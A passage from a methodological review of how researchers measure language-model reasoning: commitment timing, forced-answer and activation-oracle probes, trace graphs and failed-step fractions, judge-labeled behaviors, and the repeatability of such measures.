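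Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, used a more indirect measure. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to look up facts. They then compared its activations at the fourth step across the runs of each question, expecting runs that had settled to have similar activations. When the activations were more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of −0.35).

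That association came entirely from the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57. On the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful, it was −0.02. Overlap in the retrieved text also explained much of the association. Runs that had retrieved similar text had similar activations and behaved similarly, and the association disappeared once Mehta and Datta adjusted for the overlap.

Similarity also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mehta and Datta conclude that the measure detects stable behavior but can't show that an agent settled too soon.

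They also tried to make the agent settle by telling it, partway through a run, to commit to a reasoning strategy. In comparison runs, they gave it neutral filler of the same length instead. The instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with the filler. Encouraging commitment did not noticeably increase errors in this experiment, as accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the filler.

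The evidence so far doesn't support using early settling as an error detector. A fair test would compare early-settling and late-settling runs of the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions couldn't explain the result. Such a test needs questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these can be scarce. In Mehta and Datta's data, the agent was right in all ten runs on 64 of the 100 questions and wrong in all ten on 23, leaving 13 with mixed results. A different measure, the position of the first mistaken step in a trace, may be more useful for catching errors.

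### Commitment only in hindsight

All definitions based on a preferred answer use the end of the response to decide what counted as commitment earlier. In the worked example, someone watching the trace as it appeared would have seen a 91% preference for "no" at token 200 and could not have known that it would reverse by token 300.

Zhang and colleagues tested a stopping rule that uses only what an observer could see at the time. It stops as soon as δ reaches 2 in either direction and has favored the same answer at the last three positions. On the three even-or-odd tasks, the answer favored at that point matched the model's eventual answer 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. On the comparison task, where the preference rarely changed sides, it matched 95% of the time.

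Rules tuned on other runs of the same task did much better, matching the final answer in 90 to 100% of new runs in the stricter repeat. But the tuned rules for the even-or-odd tasks applied only once the model was at least 65% of the way to its verdict, when it had already written out much of the arithmetic. They also required a rough estimate of the response's length, which is easy to make for a five-line template and hard for open-ended reasoning.

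Methods that identify commitment in hindsight can find a commitment time even if nothing like a decision took place, because any preference that ends up somewhere must have changed for the last time at some point. If δ starts at zero and moves up or down at random in small, equal steps, its last change of sign will fall in the first half of the trace as often as in the second. A median near the midpoint, like the 0.49 in the mazes, can therefore arise without any moment of commitment. The maze agent's reasoning was not a random walk, since it was choosing among four moves and its preference grew steadily stronger, but the median alone is weak evidence that something happened halfway through.

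For the same reason, the steps after the commitment time are not necessarily wasted. In the random example, each later step could have changed the outcome but didn't. The maze agent's preference could also still change. Even when its eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preferred move would switch at least once more.

### Whether forcing an answer creates the preference

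In a forced-answer test, the model must answer whether or not it has formed a preference, just as a person who has not thought about dinner can still say "pasta" when pressed.

Adding a single sentence to the text can also change the preferred move. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a neutral sentence before forcing the choice, the preferred move changed at 9.6% of the cuts. A sentence asserting that the second-favorite move was correct had a much larger effect. The agent switched to that move every time if the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 0.95 or more.

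A test can also favor one answer by default. With no reasoning at all, gpt-oss-20b gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended in a move to the right. The corresponding figure for decisions that ended in "up" or "down" was 0.14. Decisions for "right" also appeared to settle earliest, at a median of 0.39 of the trace, while those for "down" settled latest, at 0.61. The default may explain part of this difference, since a run that ends on the default answer never has to switch preference and so can look settled from the start.

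A baseline from unrelated text can reveal such a default. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) used one in studying a trick question: a user who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo took activations from the small model Qwen3-8B before it gave its recommendation and passed them to an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, the oracle answered "drive" 83% of the time, so its "walk" answers were more informative than its "drive" answers. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six that ended with Qwen3-8B correctly recommending driving.

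The wording of the oracle's question mattered just as much. As a check, Jo used activations from the point where the model was already writing "walk". The oracle identified the answer in only 2 of 16 runs when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", but in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" A researcher who used only the first question could have concluded that the model had no preference.

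Other checks are more reassuring. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran the forced-answer test at the end of completed traces, and the forced answer matched the model's actual answer 98.3 to 100% of the time. They also replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another question. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points in both models tested, so the forced answers depended on what the model had written about that question. Zhang and colleagues scored the bare words "yes" and "no" in place of the full closing line, and the higher-scoring answer was the same at 89 to 100% of positions.

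Answers improved as Carlon and colleagues kept more of the reasoning. Qwen3-14B got 50.4% of a set of mixed exam questions right with no reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192. The reasoning changed the answer for the better on many of these questions, since accuracy would have stayed flat if the model had always settled on an answer at the start and used the reasoning only to justify it.

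These results show that a forced answer reflects the text up to the cut, but not that the model had formed the preference before the interruption. Carlon and colleagues write that their readings measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided". Commitment timing is therefore best understood as the point after which interrupting the model would always have produced the same answer.

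### Formats that demand an early answer

The layout of a response can also determine when the model commits to an answer in writing. If the format puts the answer first, the model has to continue from that answer when it writes the explanation.

Jo asked Qwen3-8B the car wash question under five system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. One prompt required a structured answer with an "Action:" line near the start. All 40 responses sampled under that prompt wrongly recommended walking, half of them after a reasoning trace and half without one. Under the other four prompts, 85 to 100% of responses made the same mistake.

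Jo suggests that the early slot locks the answer in. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With the same role instruction and no required format, 90% of responses were wrong, so the format could have added at most two errors in each set of 20. The study also used only one question, which the model nearly always got wrong.

A format can also delay the textual commitment. Zhang and colleagues' template required four lines of working before the verdict, so part of the lead they measured was the time the model took to fill in those lines. A long lead under such a template doesn't mean that the model delayed an answer it could have given sooner.

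Length limits can also distort results. When Jo first limited the model to 1,024 tokens, reasoning before the answer seemed to reduce the error rate to between 45 and 95%, depending on the prompt. But most of the responses with no recommendation were traces that had hit the limit, and the improvement disappeared with 4,096 tokens. A truncated trace has no answer onset, so excluding these traces from an analysis mainly removes the responses in which the model was slowest to settle on an answer.

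### When there was no earlier choice

Sometimes a model has not settled on an answer before it gives one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers "7". The model may not have chosen 7 before that question, though it is natural to assume that it had.

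Now suppose a researcher plays the game many times, with the model always picking its most probable token until the user asks for the number. The text up to that point is the same in every game. That text determines the model's activations, so they are the same too. If the model then picks its final answer partly at random, it may say 7 in one game and 3 in another. Identical activations can't contain a different secret number for each game, so the difference must have arisen while the model was answering.

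Shkolnikov ran a version of the game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with ten numbered options. When Shkolnikov only told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten. When the conversation included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. When the models picked an option at random and Shkolnikov added the pick to the conversation, their later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

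The argument does not rule out early preferences. A model might lean towards 7 in every game, and a forced-answer test with no reasoning would detect that. But this tendency would be common to all the runs, so it would be a mistake to describe it as a choice that one run had made and kept hidden.

Reasoning traces are different because their text varies from run to run and can record a choice. If a model writes "I'll take 7" in a trace that the user can't see, and the model can still read that trace later, then it has a secret number. Two runs of the same prompt can't favor different answers while their texts are identical, so any difference in what they settled on can begin no earlier than the first token where their texts differ.

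## How reasoning branches, fails and checks itself

A model might work straight towards its answer, or try three approaches and give up on two. Commitment timing doesn't show which it did, but researchers can measure the difference by turning the reasoning trace into a graph, with a node for each step and a link wherever one step builds on another.

### From a trace to a graph

Suppose a user asks who won a race between Anna, Ben and Cara, given that Ben finished right behind Cara and that Anna didn't win. The model writes this invented trace:

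| Step | Text | Words | Builds on | Kind of text | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I can test each possible winner in turn. | 8 | the question | progress | kept |
| 2 | Suppose that Ben wins. | 4 | step 1 | progress | abandoned |
| 3 | Wait, Ben has to finish right behind Cara. | 8 | step 2 | review | abandoned |
| 4 | Instead, suppose Cara wins. | 4 | step 1 | progress | kept |
| 5 | Then Ben comes second and Anna comes last. | 8 | step 4 | progress | kept |
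| 6 | Let me check the clues. Both still hold. | 8 | step 5 | review | kept |

Step 4 builds on step 1, not step 3, because the model has stopped considering Ben and returned to its list of possible winners. The graph therefore splits at step 1, with one branch ending at step 3 and the other leading to the answer.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, have Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw such graphs. Claude reads a whole trace and writes code for Graphviz, a program that draws diagrams. Its instructions ask for one node per distinct step, plus a node for the problem and one for the final answer. A link should run from one step to another only if the later step uses something from the earlier one, and a new attempt should branch from the place where it started, not from the dead end before it. Claude colors failed attempts pink and the other steps blue. The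 failed-step fraction is then

failed-step fraction = failed nodes / all nodes

The race trace has eight nodes, counting the question and the answer, and two of them failed, so its failed-step fraction is 2/8, or 25%. A node counts as failed if the model abandoned it, whether or not it was wrong. If the model had stopped after step 2 and answered "Ben", the fraction would have been zero even though the answer was wrong.

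The review ratio measures how much of a reasoning trace goes back over earlier material. A program splits the trace at expressions such as "Wait", "Instead" and "Let me check". Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then reads each chunk along with the five chunks on either side and labels it as progress or review. Review includes checking, restating and undoing earlier material.

review ratio = characters in review chunks / all characters

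The race trace has cuts before steps 3, 4 and 6. If we count words instead of characters, 16 of its 40 words are review, a review ratio of 40%. Step 2 raises only the failed-step fraction, step 6 raises only the review ratio, and step 3 raises both.

Both measures depend on accurate labels. Feng and colleagues labeled 30 traces themselves, and Maverick's labels matched theirs for about 89% of the text (a kappa of about 0.77). Most of Maverick's errors were labeling review as progress, so the measured ratios are probably a little low. For the graphs, Feng and colleagues report only that all of Claude's code ran, which doesn't show that Claude put the links in the right places. The failed-step fraction also depends on the size of the nodes. If Claude had treated steps 2 and 3 as a single step, the fraction would have been 1/7, or 14%.

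### Comparing traces of the same question

Hard questions tend to produce both long, messy traces and wrong answers. A researcher who pools traces from many questions can easily mistake this pattern for evidence that long traces cause errors. For example, a model might answer one easy and one hard question 20 times each, with every trace either short (2,000 words) or long (4,000 words).

| | Short traces correct | Long traces correct |
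|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Hard question | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Both together | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Long and short traces are equally accurate on each question. When the questions are pooled, long traces appear much less accurate, and length has a correlation of −0.30 with correctness. This correlation arises entirely because the hard question produces longer traces.

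Feng and colleagues remove differences between questions by subtracting each question's average from the value for each of its traces. They do this for both the feature and correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The easy question has an average length of 2,500 words and an average correctness of 0.8, so a correct 2,000-word trace becomes −500 for length and +0.2 for correctness. After the same subtraction for all 40 traces, the correlation between length and correctness is zero. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong drop out, because their traces don't differ in correctness.

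The method controls for difficulty but not for everything that varies between runs. A poor first idea could lead to both more dead ends and a wrong answer, without the dead ends causing the error. Feng and colleagues also sampled most models at four temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0, and a high temperature might make traces both messier and less accurate. Temperature can't fully explain their results, because they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet only at 1.0 and its results for the failed-step fraction agreed with those of the other models.

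### Abandoned steps and wrong answers

The study covered ten reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek R1 and two smaller models distilled from it, three Qwen3 models and two GPT-oss models. Each model answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, 16 times each.

For the same question, shorter traces and traces with less review were usually more accurate, with exceptions such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did better in mathematics when it reviewed more. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent of the three measures. A lower fraction correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models in both subjects, and every correlation was statistically significant. In mathematics, the relationships were clearest on the harder questions.

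With a few thousand traces, even a correlation of about 0.05 can be significant, so a consistently significant correlation may still be weak. Feng and colleagues also tried more than a dozen other features of the graph, so the best one may have come out ahead partly by luck, as with Mosteller and Wallace's 20 best words. But luck is unlikely to explain a result that holds for ten models, and the measure was also useful on new problems.

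Those problems came from AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition with 30 questions. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per question and took the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. This improved accuracy for every model, by roughly 5 to 13% over picking a trace at random. Picking the shortest trace or the one with the least review helped most models, but generally by less.

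On 30 questions, such a gain is about two to four more right answers. The error bars come from resampling the traces and not the questions, so they don't show how much the gain might vary on another competition. The study also didn't compare this method with taking the most common of the 64 answers, which needs no graph.

Feng and colleagues describe the selection result as causal evidence, but a symptom can be as useful for selection as a cause. A nurse can find the sickest patients by taking their temperatures, even though the fever didn't cause the infection.

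One of their selection results is also unexplained. On another 180 competition questions, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review cut the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. They suspect that Qwen had trained on these questions, but memorized answers should be correct, so a fault in the data seems at least as likely.

In every model, correctness had little or no correlation with how far into the graph the first failed step came. Feng and colleagues conclude that the amount of failed work matters more than when it happens.

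They don't show what the failed-step fraction, which predicts errors, indicates about a model's state. In a separate analysis, they used a version of the forced-answer test on traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B, with eight answers at each cut. The entropy of the answers fell along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. They left entropy out of their correlation tests, so it remains unknown whether models stay uncertain for longer in traces with many abandoned steps.

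### Deleting the dead ends

To test whether abandoned branches cause errors, Feng and colleagues edited traces that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B. They cut each trace at the end of an abandoned branch and had the model generate eight continuations from that point. They repeated this after deleting the branch and after replacing it with a short summary. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

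| Model | Edited branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. In three of the four rows, replacing it with a summary worked almost as well, so the harm in those cases seems to come from the detailed text of the failed attempt rather than the information that it failed. For the first branch in GPT-oss-120B's traces, though, the summary raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

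This is better causal evidence than the selection result because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect. However, they edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The text up to the end of each branch had already led to one wrong answer, and deleting the branch let the model restart from an earlier point, which may explain some of the gain. Deleting an equally long stretch of reasoning that the model had not abandoned would show how much. The experiment also didn't test whether dead ends help in traces that end correctly, where they might rule something out.

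### Learning from the whole tree

The failed-step fraction reduces a graph to one number. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, instead train a classifier on the whole structure. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, has another model, DeepSeek-V3, do most of the work of turning a trace into a tree, in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps.
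2. A program splits the full trace into "thoughts" at expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. It labels how each thought relates to the one before: continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
5. The tool adds the thoughts to the tree in order. A thought that moves on to a later step goes below the previous thought. One that returns to an earlier step, or stays on the same one, starts a new branch.

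For the race trace, the sketch might be "list the possible winners, pick one, test it". The sentence "Instead, suppose Cara wins" returns to the second step, so it starts a new branch from the list of winners, as it did in the graph.

Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses from each of five reasoning models on each of four benchmarks. They trained a graph neural network, which takes nodes and links as input, to tell the two groups apart. Its average accuracy was 71 to 77%, depending on the reasoning model, about 5.6 percentage points higher than that of a classifier that used only length. The gain was 7 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, but less than 2 points on programming problems.

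Part of the gain on MMLU-Pro may come from differences between subjects. In another test, a classifier could use one model's trees to tell whether a response came from a mathematics or a science benchmark 83.5% of the time, while length did no better than guessing. A classifier that can recognize the subject from a tree's shape can also predict wrong answers by learning which subjects the model is bad at. Jiang and colleagues pooled responses to different questions, so their results can't separate this effect from any real difference between good and bad reasoning.

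They also looked for the parts of each tree that most influenced the classifier. Some wrong answers came from trees with too many explorations or checks at a single point, and others from trees that went almost straight to a late step or skipped steps altogether. If both extremes are signs of faulty reasoning, a measure such as the failed-step fraction will miss the second kind, because a trace that never explores an alternative contains no abandoned steps.

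### When giving up is the right move

In the race trace, the model was right to give up on Ben, yet the failed-step fraction counts this against it. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates justified switches from premature ones. It uses puzzles and planning tasks with fixed rules, so a program can track what a trace has established and calculate whether a correct solution was still possible when the model switched.

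They found that words such as "alternatively" are a poor guide to premature switching. A detector based on these words flagged many steps, but half of those steps had left a branch that could no longer work. A researcher who treated every such word as a sign of a problem would often penalize sensible reasoning.

Premature switching also had little connection with wrong answers. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B traces of the same length on the same task. The odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times as high when the model abandoned a workable branch, but 2.90 times as high when it made a deduction that the established facts didn't allow. Abandoning a workable branch mainly delayed the model, which spent a median of 21% of the trace elsewhere before it returned or finished.

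Li and colleagues measure something different from Feng and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The failed-step fraction used by Feng and colleagues measures how much of a trace is abandoned work, while Li and colleagues ask whether a trace contains a premature switch at all. Comparing traces of equal length may also hide some of the harm, since dead ends make traces longer. Li and colleagues' labels are also weakest for premature switches. Expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as premature switching, compared with 78% for unsupported deductions. Errors in the labels would pull the odds ratio towards 1.

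The result for the first failed step may understate how much timing matters. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model score each line for how strongly it reversed earlier reasoning. At a moderate threshold, the first reversal on the 2024 problems typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, so an early reversal was not a bad sign. Late reversals distinguished the wrong traces, and they also tended to come in clusters. In the last twentieth of the trace, 21 to 25% of lines in wrong traces were reversals, compared with 4 to 5% in correct ones.

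The depth of the first failed step can't capture this pattern, because it ignores everything after that step. But Rezazadeh and Davoodi's main comparisons pool all the problems, so harder problems may account for some of the late reversals. With 100 traces per problem, their data would be ideal for comparing traces of the same problem.

An outright mistake is different again from a dead end. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, split traces on grid puzzles into single claims and check the claims against the puzzle. They then measure how focused the reasoning is. Imagine starting at a random opening claim and following links at random until they run out. If H is the entropy of how often such walks visit each claim, V the number of claims in the trace and C the number needed to state the solution, then

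efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

Suppose a trace has 64 claims and the solution needs 16. Efficiency is 0 if the walks visit all 64 equally often, 0.5 if they are as spread out as an even choice among 32 claims, and 1 if they are as spread out as an even choice among 16. Berdoz and colleagues show two correct traces of one puzzle from the same model, one focused and one diffuse. Both would get the same score for correctness. More efficient traces also tended to make their first mistake deeper in the graph. This doesn't contradict the result for the first failed step, since a model can abandon a branch that contains no mistake and build on a mistake without noticing.

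### What training adds to a trace

Post-training adds a good deal of visible exploring and checking to a model's traces. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* tests whether the behaviors it adds are the ones that go with right answers. The study covers 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks, three of them text-only and three with images. The models are small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether each trace showed nine behaviors, such as planning, considering alternatives or expressing doubt. The researchers then calculated each behavior's association with correctness, which they call Behavioral Lift:

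Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

On the text benchmarks, for example, models were right in 51.4% of traces that acknowledged uncertainty and 65.3% of those that didn't, so the Lift is −13.9 percentage points.

| Behavior | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift, text | Lift, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% of traces | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
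| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |

Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty about three to seven times as often as the comparison models, depending on which of the six benchmarks was used, but traces that acknowledged uncertainty were less often correct. Hypothesis testing, the behavior closest to option breadth within a response, had almost no association with correctness.

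These figures pool different questions, so difficulty could explain the negative Lift for uncertainty. To check this, the researchers collected eight traces per problem from each of two Qwen3-4B models on 250 mathematics problems. In the reasoning model, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were 0.6 points more accurate than other traces of the same question, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In the ordinary chat model, they were 9.4 points less accurate. Acknowledged doubt in the reasoning model therefore seems to have reflected mainly how hard the question was, and it didn't help predict which attempts at that question would fail.

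For self-correction, by contrast, comparing the reasoning model's traces on the same question gave a larger accuracy difference than pooling the data did. Traces that corrected themselves were 26.7 percentage points more accurate than others on the same question. The pooled data probably hide some of the benefit, because models have more to correct on hard questions. Among traces in which GPT-4o had found a fault, those with a self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in the right answer.

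That doesn't necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that less review usually goes with higher accuracy. The self-correction label records whether a correction happened, while the review ratio records how much of the text is review of any kind. A model can correct a mistake in one sentence, or use half the trace to recheck steps that were already right.

### A judge that knew the answer

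Three other models also labeled 600 of the mathematics traces to test how far the results depended on GPT-4o. Their agreement with GPT-4o varied by behavior and by model.

| Behavior | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 0.71–0.79 |
| Correcting itself | 0.53–0.82 |
| Calibrating confidence | 0.56–0.81 |
| Testing hypotheses | 0.51–0.59 |

Averaged over all the labels, kappa between models was only 0.46 to 0.56. The researchers also checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 decisions, a kappa of 0.90. That is much higher, perhaps because people who verify a label tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong.

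A bigger problem is that GPT-4o received the correct answer along with each trace. This matters for confidence calibration, which had one of the highest Lifts, at +79.6 points on text. GPT-4o was supposed to mark it when the certainty a model expressed fit the strength of its reasoning, so a trace with weak reasoning and suitably low confidence should have qualified. GPT-4o marked it in 84.7% of the correct text traces but in only 0.6% of the wrong ones, or about 20 out of 3,150, even though 30.8% of the wrong traces acknowledged uncertainty. Some of those probably still ended on an overconfident answer, but probably not nearly all of them. More likely, GPT-4o used the correct answers it was given to identify the wrong ones, and then labeled the confidence behind them as misplaced.

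The researchers' main defense is that GPT-4o marked calibration in only 3.4% of lucky guesses, which reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but in 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning. The label therefore doesn't just track whether the answer was right. However, GPT-4o also labeled which traces were lucky guesses, and a judge that rates a trace poorly overall may give it lower marks for every behavior. In their other check, the researchers randomly changed up to 20% of the labels, and the ranking of behaviors stayed largely the same. But random changes can't reproduce a bias that always favors correct traces, and other judges that saw the answers could share that bias.

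The results for uncertainty and hypothesis testing are safer, because phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "suppose" appear in the text whatever the answer. But a judge that can tell an answer is wrong might mark uncertainty more readily, which would make the Lift for uncertainty too negative. Running the same judge without the answers would show how large these effects are.

A small prompting experiment avoids the problem by scoring accuracy against an answer key. When the researchers told a Qwen3-4B reasoning model to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on one mathematics benchmark and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another. Constant hedging can evidently interfere with reasoning, but the experiment can't show what doubt indicates when a model expresses it unprompted.

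## Whether the measurements repeat

A shape feature is only as dependable as its labels, and models that judge reasoning traces often disagree about which behaviors a trace contains. Repeatability can mean that annotators agree on the labels, that a feature comes out about the same when one model repeats a task, or that differences between models hold across tasks. For example, if question rate is a trait, a model that asks more questions than other models when fixing code should also ask more when planning a trip.

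A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that counts question marks gets the same count from the same text every time, but the model may write five questions in one reply and none in the next.

### How noisy a rate is

Suppose a reply has 20 sentences and three of them are questions, a question rate of 15%. If each sentence is an independent draw, the usual 95% interval for the model's underlying rate is

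p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of sentences. This gives −1% to 31%, which includes impossible values. If the reply had no questions, the interval would have no width at all, as if 20 sentences could prove that the model never asks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 observations, it contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

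(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Questions | Sentences | Question rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0% | 0 to 56% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0 to 16% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% | 5 to 36% |
| 15 | 100 | 15% | 9 to 23% |
| 150 | 1,000 | 15% | 13 to 17% |

A three-sentence reply without a question is therefore compatible with a model that asks something in every other sentence.

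Comparing two rates takes even more text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 15% and 20%, n is about 900 sentences.

That figure is for independent sentences, but questions probably cluster, as the word "according" did in Madison's writing. If each reply has m sentences and ρ is the correlation between sentences in the same reply, the required number of sentences grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 sentences per reply and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 2,600 sentences, or 130 replies.

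Clustering can matter much more than that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on popular benchmarks, where several questions can share one passage, standard errors that allow for clustering can be over three times the naive ones. A threefold increase has the same effect as losing eight-ninths of the data. Researchers can't easily predict how large this effect will be. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate ρ well enough to plan the main trial.

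### Agreement between annotators

More text doesn't help if annotators can't agree on the labels. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts what agents do into 10 broad actions (such as planning and reasoning), 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. When people independently labeled 90 quotes from agent runs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for the broad actions, 0.44 for the sub-actions and 0.27 for the detailed categories.

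Two of the behaviors that matter most here are categories at the detailed level. Asking a person for clarification falls under the broad action "grounding", which also includes running code and navigating websites, and generating candidate options falls under "reasoning". Only commitment has its own broad action, "deciding".

On the detailed categories, AI annotators agreed with each other much more than they agreed with a human annotator. Three models had a joint kappa of 0.65, but each model's kappa with the human was only 0.27 to 0.33. The two comparisons used different quotes, and the one between models included only quotes that all three had picked out. Even so, the gap suggests that models share labeling tendencies that people don't have, so agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are right.

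Running one judge repeatedly is an even weaker check. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between runs shows only that the scores would repeat with the same prompt and the same judge model. If a prompt leads the judge to count every closing offer as a question, the judge will do so on every run.

The choice of judge can affect a score more than the text does. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same calls. Differences between the calls accounted for 74% of the variance in scores for sentiment, but only 13% for integrity and 4% for specificity of language. Sentiment measures are therefore more repeatable, at least compared with measures of abstract qualities that a judge has to interpret. Identifying a question mark takes much less interpretation than judging integrity, but identifying a "premature switch" or an "option considered"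 may not.

### Agreement between samples

When a model repeats a task, the options it lists change quite a lot. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts asking for a list to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for users in Germany and in the United States. Two lists from the same prompt, website and country had an average overlap of 0.60, equivalent to two eight-item lists sharing six items. The first item differed 32% of the time.

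The first item could change even when the list contained the same items. This matters for measures of commitment that treat the first option named as the model's choice. When the most frequent first item led the next by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the top two were within 10 points of each other, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

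These websites search the web before they answer, so some of the variation may come from the search. But two ChatGPT responses that used the same search query and cited the same sites still differed. The individual prompt accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in stability, while topic, website and country together accounted for less than 5%. The researchers' own prompts gave more stable lists than prompts from existing collections, so a study that uses only purpose-written prompts may overstate how well its features repeat.

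The number of options in a response also varies from run to run. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Differences between models explained 51% of the variance in the number of ideas, and differences between runs of the same model and prompt explained 34%. The wording of the prompt explained only 4%, though none of the versions asked for a particular number of ideas. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 13.7 ideas and Qwen 3 235B averaged 48.3. The number of options is therefore partly a trait of the model, but it varies too much between runs for a single response to estimate that trait well.

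Agents seem to repeat the order of their actions more consistently than the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an average consistency score of 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, and 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. But when Mehta (2026) ran four models on 200 questions in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, they produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. For one model, runs first diverged at the second step in half of the tasks.

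Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, researchers need to test whether their measurements repeat. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), rounding differences and unannounced model updates can still change the output. Some services store a response and return it when they receive the same prompt again, so a researcher who doesn't switch this off could report perfect repeatability after sampling the model only once.

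### Searching for traits in agent runs

Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability across tasks on a much larger scale. They collected 345,667 agent runs that other researchers had published from 21 benchmarks. They removed unsuitable runs and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803 runs covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses.

They calculated 318 features for each run. For 211 of these, the model GPT-OSS-120B picked out up to three short quotes per step and labeled them with the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues. These 211 features use only the taxonomy's ten broad actions. The other 107 are scores from the word-counting program LIWC, applied after a program had removed code, file paths and similar material.

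Some tasks require more planning than others, and some harnesses tell the agent to plan. Zhao and colleagues therefore modeled each feature's value y in a run as

y = μ + α + β + γ + e

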